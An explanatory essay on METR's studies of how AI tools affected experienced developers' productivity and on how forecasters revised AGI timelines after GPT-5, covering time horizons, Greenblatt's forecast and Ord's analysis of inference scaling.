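For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had already worked on for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old, with around 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards for new contributions.

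Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. METR gave them subscriptions and some basic training. Nearly all had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent on any changes a colleague asked for on review.

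Using a coin flip to decide when programmers could use AI kept them from choosing it for easier or harder work, which could have biased the comparison. The list of tasks was also fixed in advance, so nobody could look more productive just by producing more code.

### How METR calculated the difference

The researchers wanted to know the percentage change in time caused by AI:

$$S = \frac{\text{mean time with AI allowed}}{\text{mean time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

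If tasks take 100 minutes on average without AI and 119 minutes with it, *S* is 119/100 − 1 = 0.19, so AI makes the work take 19% longer. A negative *S* would mean that AI saves time.

Dividing the two raw averages from the trial gives 34%. But chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' forecasts of how long each would take without AI. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the AI tasks took 134 minutes on average and the others 100, but developers had expected the AI tasks to take 13% longer in any case. The fair comparison is then 134 with 113, and the slowdown is 19%. The researchers made this correction with a regression:

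$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*T* is the time task *i* took, AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not, and *T̂* is the developer's forecast for doing the task without AI. The last term is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β measures the effect of allowing AI on the logarithm of time. It was about 0.17, so allowing AI multiplied the time by *e*<sup>0.17</sup>, or about 1.19. Including the forecasts introduces no bias, because developers made them before the coin flip that decided whether they could use AI.

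### What everyone expected

The researchers had also asked outside experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. Everyone got the direction wrong:

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before starting | 24% less |
| The developers, after finishing | 20% less |
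| Measured | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

Most surprisingly, the developers still misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points after they had done the work. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the times those tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at estimating time in general.

The interval only just excludes zero, and it was somewhat wider when calculated with a method that allowed for differences between developers. So the trial is much stronger evidence against the 38% time saving experts expected than for a slowdown of any particular size.

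### Why AI cost them time

The screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the model's output and doing nothing visible.

Becker and colleagues then went through 21 possible causes, including flaws in their own experiment. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

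One of the five was overconfidence in AI. Nobody had to use it, but developers who wrongly believed it was helping had no reason to stop.

Two more causes were related to what the developers already knew. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best, and helped with unfamiliar ones. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought AI had saved him three hours. The developers also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it. Without that knowledge, models made edits in the wrong places, as new contributors do.

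The projects' size and complexity also made the work harder for the models, which sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code. Lastly, the models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them reported having to change AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the results and solving it by hand.

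A participant who maintains a JavaScript imitation of a web browser had similar trouble. He expected to fix one speed problem in half an hour, but it took over four hours with AI. The models' code didn't follow the project's style, even with many examples in neighbouring files. One model's output used a made-up constant that was not in the web standard and included arguments for keeping it. But he found that AI made repetitive work more fun, which may help explain why working with it felt faster. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

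METR later found the same gap between code that works and code that experts want. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

Inexperience with the tools does not clearly explain the slowdown. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as the others, and nobody improved noticeably over the first 30 to 50 hours. Much longer practice at first seemed to help, because the only developer known to have more than 50 hours on Cursor worked about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then told METR that he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduced the apparent benefit of long experience to about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether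 long experience helps.

The developers may also have done more ambitious work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of each task, but this could be chance, and those who thought they had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others. METR had better evidence against some other explanations. The slowdown was almost the same whether time was measured from screen recordings or from the developers' own reports. Developers used AI in only three of 54 recordings of tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Paying them by the hour rewarded slow work, but it did so whether or not AI was allowed.

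All these comparisons split a small trial into smaller pieces, and the researchers called their conclusions about causes speculative.

### Would another trial find the same?

METR's interval accounts for chance differences among the tasks, but not for the effects of the setting. Another trial with the same AI but different developers, projects or instructions might give a different result, and one trial is not enough to estimate how different.

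A 2026 reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, uses existing estimates, from collections of medical and economic trials, of how much results vary when many teams study the same question. If results on AI vary as much, the probability that early-2025 tools slowed developers down on average is between 66% and 79%. Under one of the economic estimates, a repeat of the METR trial could plausibly find anything from work going 2.4 times faster to work taking 2.8 times as long.

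Nobody knows whether programming trials vary as much as medical ones, but the calculation is a good reason not to treat 19% as a general fact about AI and programmers. Becker and colleagues gave a similar warning, saying that their results were consistent with AI giving large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that future models might well speed up the same developers on the same projects.

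### What the trial meant for AGI dates

The trial was weak evidence about when AGI would arrive because it measured only how people performed when working with early-2025 models. A tool that slows an expert down one year may do the expert's job a few years later. In preliminary tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a task alone, but they left out tests and documentation or broke the project's style rules.

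The slowdown also does not necessarily conflict with METR's rising time horizons. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers on METR's own code, so a model that can do an hour of a newcomer's work there may save a maintainer only 3 to 12 minutes. Writing the prompt and checking the answer could easily take longer than that.

The trial cast more doubt on estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up human work. Anyone predicting that AI will accelerate its own development needs such an estimate, and much of the available evidence came from asking people, as Anthropic did in surveys of its staff. METR's developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, but they had actually taken 19% longer, an uplift of 0.84. If researchers at AI companies were making the same mistake, a reported acceleration might not exist. Lifland later gave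 the trial as a reason for lengthening a forecast.

AI was not necessarily slowing those researchers down too. Much of their code may be newer and more disposable than the code in a ten-year-old public project, and they may have had better models. The trial showed that their impressions of AI's effect on their speed could be badly wrong, but it did not measure the actual effect for them.

### Developers who would not work without AI

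METR began a second experiment in August 2025, as open-source developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results that February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them.

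The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Developers new to the study took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect. The returning developers' interval also overlaps slightly with the first trial's, although a change from 19% slower to 18% faster is hard to attribute entirely to chance.

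The main difficulty was that many developers now refused to give up AI for half their work. Some would not join the experiment. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One held back any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

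Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most can hide a speed-up. For example, a developer might have eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and two ten-hour tasks that AI would cut to five hours each. All ten tasks would take 36 hours without AI and 26 hours with it, which is 28% less. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, though METR thought rising expectations of AI mattered more. Even after submitting a task, some developers were less likely to finish it if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others struggled to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the AI agent ran.

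METR thought these problems probably made its estimates of the speedup too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The selection doesn't seem to have affected most tasks or developers, which limits the bias, but the people missing from the experiment were probably the ones who used AI most.

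The same thing may have happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. One participant later admitted to withholding important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. If others did the same, the first trial overstated the slowdown.

The new developers' small gain also doesn't quite fit METR's explanation of the first result. They came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where by that explanation AI should have helped more. But the two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference between them may be due to chance.

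### What technical workers reported in 2026

Because the experiment had run into trouble, METR went back to asking people, but more carefully. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. Its report, published in May, distinguished between how much AI sped up work and how much value it added. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed the chart.

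The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times its value without AI. On one of these questions, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

The survey's figure for March 2025, 1.3, is close to what developers believed in METR's first trial, which was under way that month. Those developers thought AI tools made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84. The survey asked different people about value instead of time, so 1.3 could still be right for them. But it is so close to a known overestimate that it gives little reason to trust the 2 reported for 2026.

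METR also had doubts about the reported gains. It examined the claims of seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

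The rising trend is more believable than the level only if people exaggerate by about the same amount each year, which nobody has measured. The first trial is the only one METR knows of that collected both estimates and measurements of the same thing from the same people.

### Measurements that did not take AI away

Researchers can measure AI's effect without asking people to give it up by studying those who adopt it at different times. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. They estimated that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed code changes) into their projects than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted all four months, so it was not just due to the tools' novelty.

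These engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% is what agents added. They also chose whether to start using agents. If an engineer started at the beginning of a busy project, some of the extra output would have come anyway.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 companies. AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried through to the companies' software output. When programmers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review changes, wrote more comments and sent more of the code back for revision. METR's developers similarly saved time writing code but lost time checking it. Progress in AI research may therefore speed up less than coding does.

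In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this interruption to test how much the better model helped. It tracked 297 Fable 5 users on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared changes in their results with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, to cancel out anything that affected both groups. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

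That is less damning than the title suggests. Before Fable 5 came out, the programmers who went on to use it were already merging about 93% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers who opened the pull requests had merged 95% of them themselves, usually without anybody else's approval. A better model might have produced better code or saved hours of work without changing the merge rate.

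METR got a very different result when it gave everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older model. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

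This design avoids the problem that spoiled the second experiment, because nobody has to work without AI and nobody chooses the task. However, it measures only the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain over working without AI. The study was also a pilot with a single task, whose goal was unusually clear because a program's running time is easy to measure. Fable 5 could be much better at such work and still make little difference to a maintainer whose main concern is whether a change fits the project.

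Measuring individual programmers also doesn't establish how much faster a whole company improves its models. In a July 2026 research update, Thomas Kwa of METR approached this question using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. The argument depends on those assumptions and on a count of output, the sort of measure METR had designed its first trial to avoid.

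METR then studied Anthropic's progress directly. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with around 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

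## Why did GPT-5 lead some forecasters to expect AGI later?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four weeks after METR published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Many people had hoped GPT-5 would be as big an advance as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but its performance was roughly in line with existing trends. Much of the public's disappointment had other causes. Some forecasters, however, decided that AGI was less likely to arrive by the earliest predicted dates because GPT-5 had not beaten the trend.

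### What OpenAI promised and what it released

GPT-5's name alone raised expectations. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford recalled that GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could follow some instructions, and GPT-4 could pass a bar exam and help programmers. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, the results so far exceeded expectations that very fast progress in 2025 seemed possible. Wildeford also repeats rumours that OpenAI had considered giving the GPT-5 name to o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, but that each fell short of what it wanted.

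OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Altman promised that even free users would get the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). An experimental OpenAI model had recently reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but Altman warned before the launch that the company would not release anything that capable "for many months", according to a reader who quoted him on Redwood Research's blog.

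GPT-5 combined a fast model that answered most questions, a slower one that reasoned through hard problems, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI reported that the reasoning model did better than o3 while writing 50 to 80% less text, and that its answers were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error. In an internal test of knowledge work from more than 40 occupations, it matched or beat experts about half the time. It also solved 74.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. These were useful improvements in cost and reliability, but unlike o1, GPT-5 did not introduce a new way of improving models.

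### A bad launch

GPT-5's router broke on the first day, sending some questions that needed the reasoning model to the fast one instead. Altman said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Meanwhile, users were sharing examples of GPT-5 getting simple maths and geography wrong. Some of those mistakes probably happened because of the router, so they were poor evidence of what OpenAI's best model could do.

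OpenAI also removed the older models from ChatGPT on the same day, without notice. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) found that losing GPT-4o was the biggest complaint on Reddit. One user relied on it for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and had no need for a better coding model. The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and he later admitted that withdrawing it so suddenly "was a mistake" (Windows Central, *It Makes Me Uneasy*, 2025). People who missed the old model's manner had a fair complaint, but it wasn't evidence about when AGI would arrive.

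Other criticism did concern capability. Wildeford focused most on testers with a good record in their own fields, and they were unexcited. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real improvement in mathematical work, and Jesse Richardson, a leading election forecaster, did not find GPT-5 good at forecasting elections. When the research group Epoch AI ran SWE-bench Verified independently, GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

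Gary Marcus went much further, writing that nobody "with intellectual integrity" could still believe that "pure scaling will get us to AGI". US officials soon cited GPT-5 to dismiss the idea that AGI was imminent. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, replied in effect that scaling was working as well as ever. GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling. Wildeford inferred from its speed that OpenAI had built it on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, so its performance was not evidence of what a much larger model would do.

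### Where GPT-5 stood on the trend

METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. The 95% interval was 1 to 4.5 hours. At 80% reliability, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, with an interval of 8 to 65 minutes, up from a previous best of 20 minutes. A forum user collected these figures in *tdko's Shortform*.

METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of about two hours therefore does not mean that it had an even chance at every two-hour task.

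The score was close to what people had expected from extrapolating the trend. Wildeford's model had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and found both increases consistent with the long-term trend. A 25-fold increase over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 4.6 doublings, or one roughly every six months.

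GPT-5 felt like a smaller advance than it was because OpenAI had continually released new models and features since GPT-4, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* attributed to competition. Someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have seen an enormous change, but a regular user of o3 got a model with a time horizon only one and a half times as long as o3's.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more than software, combining scores from nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale so that models can be compared even after one of them has reached the top of an individual test. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GPT-5 scored 150.00, close to the 150.07 that Epoch AI's trend line gave for its release date.

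That match is less impressive than it looks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI scales the index to give GPT-5 a score of 150, so only the gaps between its score and other models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI also fitted this line in September 2026 to 13 record-setting models, including GPT-5 itself.

GPT-5's gain over o3 is more informative. In April 2025, o3 was more than a point above the trend line. GPT-5 added about 3 points in under four months, while the trend would have added a little over 4. This erased o3's lead over the trend but did not bring progress below it.

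By this time, staying "on trend" also required faster progress than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. METR also said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that AI's ability to work alone on software might recently have advanced faster than its long-term trend.

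### How an on-trend model can count against early AGI

When forecasters give AGI some chance of arriving very soon, most of that chance usually comes from the possibility that progress will speed up. Each new model that fits the existing trend makes a speed-up look less likely, so the chance of early AGI falls even though progress hasn't slowed.

Here is an example with invented numbers, chosen to give the same totals as the real forecast described below. At the start of 2025, a forecaster gives a 30% chance that companies have found a way to improve models extremely fast. If they have, there is a 60% chance that AI will automate its own research by 2029. If they haven't, the chance is only 10%. The overall probability is

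$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

An important new model then comes out exactly on trend. Suppose this result is four times as likely under normal progress as under extremely fast progress. By Bayes' rule, the chance of extremely fast progress drops from 30% to about 10%, and the overall probability becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.15$$

The forecaster has lost ten percentage points, all because of a speed-up that failed to appear.

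The same result is also evidence against AI hitting a wall, so it makes very late dates less likely too. This narrows the forecast but may hardly move its median. Wildeford kept his median date for AGI at 2033. One of his readers argued that it should have moved slightly later, though the effect might be very small. The long tail of late dates makes the average of an AGI forecast later than its median, and narrowing the forecast brings the two closer together. If being on trend leaves the average unchanged, the median has to move later.

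Wildeford concluded that GPT-5 ruled out the fast scenario, in which companies would get very rapid gains by scaling up reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models. After the o3 demonstration, people thought this might happen. If they were right, he argued, "GPT-5 should have leapt". His conclusion is a little strong for one model from one company, but GPT-5's result was certainly much less likely if the fast scenario was true.

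tdko made a similar argument against *AI 2027*. One graph from that project showed the 80% horizon growing at an accelerating rate and reaching four hours by the end of 2025. With less than five months left, GPT-5 was at 25 minutes, so the horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold. SWE-bench scores were behind too, at about 75% when the scenario had 85% by the end of August.

One of the project's forecasters replied that the graph showed a simplified version of their forecasting model. GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full version's central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, though the forecaster agreed that events seemed to be moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Both points could be right, because an accelerating curve can look much like a steady one for its first few doublings. That also makes it hard to say what result from a single AI model would have refuted the full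 version.

### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published the most detailed account of how the year's results had changed a forecast. He was predicting when AI could fully automate AI research and development, which means doing all the research and engineering needed to build better AI without human labour. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives these probabilities:

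| Full automation of AI R&D by | Forecast at the start of 2025 | Forecast in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | about 25% | about 15% |
| Start of 2033 | about 50% | 45% |

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonably good case for very fast progress, because companies were still using little computation for reinforcement learning and could quickly use far more. Such progress might have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours by August, but it was only a little over two. Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. But he suspected that o3 had caused a one-time jump and that the pace since then had been closer to the historical average. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

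He then asked how long it would take to reach an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person a month. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167 \times 60}{25}\right) \approx 8.6$$

At 170 days each, 8.6 doublings take 1,470 days, or four years. METR's uncertainty about GPT-5 makes some difference to this. If the true 80% horizon was 65 minutes, the wait is 3.4 years, and if it was 8 minutes, the wait is 4.8. The doubling time matters more:

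| Average doubling time | What it assumes | AI does one-month tasks at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 85 days | Growth accelerates, and is twice as fast as Greenblatt expected | August 2027 |
| 135 days | The pace of 2025 continues | October 2028 |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's expectation | August 2029 |
| 210 days | Growth returns to its long-term rate | July 2030 |

Greenblatt thought AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially once it could do month-long tasks. But because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, he guessed that automating all research engineering would take about two more years, even with AI helping. Automating the rest of AI research, such as deciding what to investigate, might take another three months to a year and a half. Adding these to August 2029 puts full automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033. Adding central guesses doesn't give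 an exact median, but the result fits the 45% chance he gave for full automation by the start of 2033.

Full automation by the start of 2029 would need nearly everything to go faster than this. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI would manage month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would require task length to double about every 100 days (he calculated 96). Even then, he thought AI would probably not reach full automation within another year. This route therefore contributes less than 12.5 percentage points to his 15% chance of full automation by the start of 2029. The rest has to come from breakthroughs or from the later steps being surprisingly easy. He thought full automation before 2028 would most likely require a breakthrough large enough to depart from the trend.

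Greenblatt's probability of full automation by 2033 fell by only five points because two changes in his views largely offset each other. Several more months of fast, steady growth made him more confident that the trend would last, which raised the probability. But he also considered very fast progress less likely, which removed some scenarios where full automation arrived before 2033, and he judged that this mattered slightly more.

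### The disagreement with Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo had a shorter forecast based on the same graph. Greenblatt thought they differed mainly on how likely growth was to accelerate before AI could do month-long tasks. He put the chance that acceleration would make doublings average twice the speed he expected at 10 to 15%, and said Kokotajlo put it at about 35%. Doublings at that speed would bring month-long tasks forward by two years in the table above.

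*AI 2027* had argued that progress would accelerate because doubling the length of an already long task takes less new skill. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, accepted that this would eventually matter, but noted that steady growth still fitted the data well after many doublings. He also thought the argument started to apply later than Kokotajlo did. Someone who can manage a project lasting a few months probably has the skills for one lasting years, but being good at day-long tasks isn't enough for a project lasting months. Greenblatt expected AI to need to master longer tasks than people do before its skills carried over in this way.

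A commenter on the forum version of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* added that training gets harder as tasks get longer. A model learning to do eight-month tasks could need more than two months for one attempt, which would make a two-month doubling time hard to sustain. The commenter thought it was an open question whether this would outweigh the advantage of needing fewer new skills.

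Greenblatt's other disagreement with Kokotajlo was about how long it would take to get from month-long benchmark tasks to automated research engineering. Greenblatt thought it would probably take more than a year. Neither disagreement was about GPT-5, and no score it could plausibly have achieved would have settled them.

### Was this too much to conclude from one release?

A reader of Redwood Research's post objected that GPT-5 might reflect OpenAI's business strategy more than the limits of AI. The company may have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could and put pressure on Anthropic with low prices. It may even have wanted to avoid alarming the public while it developed something better.

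There is some evidence for all of these motives except the last. Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing, so a model that was cheap to run had obvious advantages. OpenAI also had the stronger mathematical model that Altman said it would hold back. According to Wildeford, the company would not have enough computing power to train a model ten times the scale of GPT-4.5 until the end of the year.

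A commenter on the forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* was not convinced by the argument that GPT-5 was just a product release. OpenAI had had more than two years and a lot of investment to build something much larger, and the commenter concluded that it had tried and could not make it work. The shortage of computing power is a simpler explanation, but a company's product choices are still some evidence of what it expects to work. Greenblatt took the apparent lack of a much better base model as some evidence that OpenAI expected smaller gains from initial training on text than from reinforcement learning.

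His main reply was that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". The launch had only prompted him to write up what he had learned over the year, and he conceded that a different title might have been more accurate. METR's other results support him. Claude Opus 4, released in May, had a horizon of 80 minutes, and Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 minutes in July. According to a commenter in tdko's thread, xAI had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning as on initial training. Grok 4 was therefore close to a direct test of the fast scenario, and it showed no leap. OpenAI's prices can't explain Anthropic's or xAI's results. All three companies may still have had better models they had not released, or xAI may have used its computation badly.

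Other readers worried that the forecast depended so heavily on METR's tasks. METR's programming trial had shown that AI-written code can work and still not be good enough for a real project. This is a good reason to expect a long wait between AI completing month-long benchmark tasks and AI automating research, and Greenblatt had allowed for that wait. It is a weaker reason to doubt how fast the time horizon was growing.

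METR's later measurements cast more doubt on Greenblatt's account of the year. In January 2026, METR retested many of the models on a larger set of tasks, including more than twice as many that take people at least eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214, and o3's from 94 to 121. This changed the estimated pace from o3 to GPT-5 from one doubling about every 200 days, which fits Greenblatt's suspicion that progress had returned to normal after o3, to one every 137 days. A pace based on two uncertain measurements is very rough, and a correction in March lowered some recent models' horizons by 10 to 20%. But GPT-5 was probably a larger advance than it had seemed when Greenblatt lengthened his forecast, which he shortened again in 2026. Its new estimated horizon was still well short of the eight hours that very fast progress might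 have produced, though eight hours is the upper end of METR's new interval of 117 to 480 minutes.

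## Were the gains from reasoning models a one-off?

GPT-5 was on trend, but by late 2025 some analysts doubted that the trend could last. Progress had sped up when reasoning models arrived. Developers improved on earlier models by training these with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and by letting them reason for much longer before answering. The second method, called inference scaling, uses more computation on each question.

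If companies could make each of these improvements only once, progress would slow, and anyone extrapolating METR's graph would expect AGI too early. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in autumn 2025 that both would be hard to repeat. Wiblin thought Ord's analysis was the best public one. He relied on it in January 2026 when he explained for 80,000 Hours why forecasters had pushed back their AGI dates in 2025.

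### Why the gains looked hard to repeat

A company pays once to train a model, but it pays for the model's thinking every time someone asks a question. Wiblin argued that companies could afford to go from no thinking time to about a minute, but that the world did not have enough chips to give ordinary questions ten or a hundred minutes.

Longer thinking also has diminishing returns. OpenAI's chart for o1 plots the model's score on a mathematics competition against the computation it spends thinking, on a logarithmic scale. The score rises in a straight line, which means that equal gains take exponentially more computation, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains. Raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much thinking.

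Reinforcement learning is a one-time cost, but scaling it up was cheap only because companies had started with so little. If it uses 1% as much computation as pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, a company can do 100 times as much of it and only double the total training bill. The next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. xAI had apparently used up the cheap increases by July 2025, when it released Grok 4.

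Ord also used OpenAI's charts to compare the two methods. Training o1 with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score only from about 33% to 66%, so matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would take about 10,000 times as much training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advised caution about this figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and there were few data points. In much smaller experiments, one reinforcement learning method had improved more than twice as fast as another with added computation, so companies had probably found better methods since o1.

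### How much came from longer thinking

Separating the two effects requires both a reasoning model and the model it was built from. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He fitted a line to the newer model's scores at different lengths of reasoning, and used it to estimate what that model would have scored if it had written as little as the older one. The total gain then has two parts:

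$$f(n_1) - b = \underbrace{[f(n_0) - b]}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{[f(n_1) - f(n_0)]}_{\text{longer thinking}}$$

Here *b* is the older model's score and *n*₀ is the number of tokens it wrote. The newer model scores *f*(*n*) when it writes *n* tokens, and *n*₁ is the most it wrote. Ord found that longer thinking accounted for most of the gain on all three tests he tried:

| Test | Gain from training | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
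|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The extra 28 points on MATH took up to 30 times as many tokens, so each question cost up to 30 times as much.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. They estimated the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's thinking, but the model still wrote about twice as much as the older one, so they overestimated the effect of training. Ord's method corrects for this. His figure of 92% for longer thinking is probably a little high, because it assumes that scores rise in a straight line, which they cannot do all the way to 100%. When he used a curve instead, he found that longer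 thinking still contributed far more than training.

This was a single pair of first-generation reasoning models. Ord wanted to know what would happen when a company applied ten times as much reinforcement learning to a model that could already reason, but outsiders didn't have the data.

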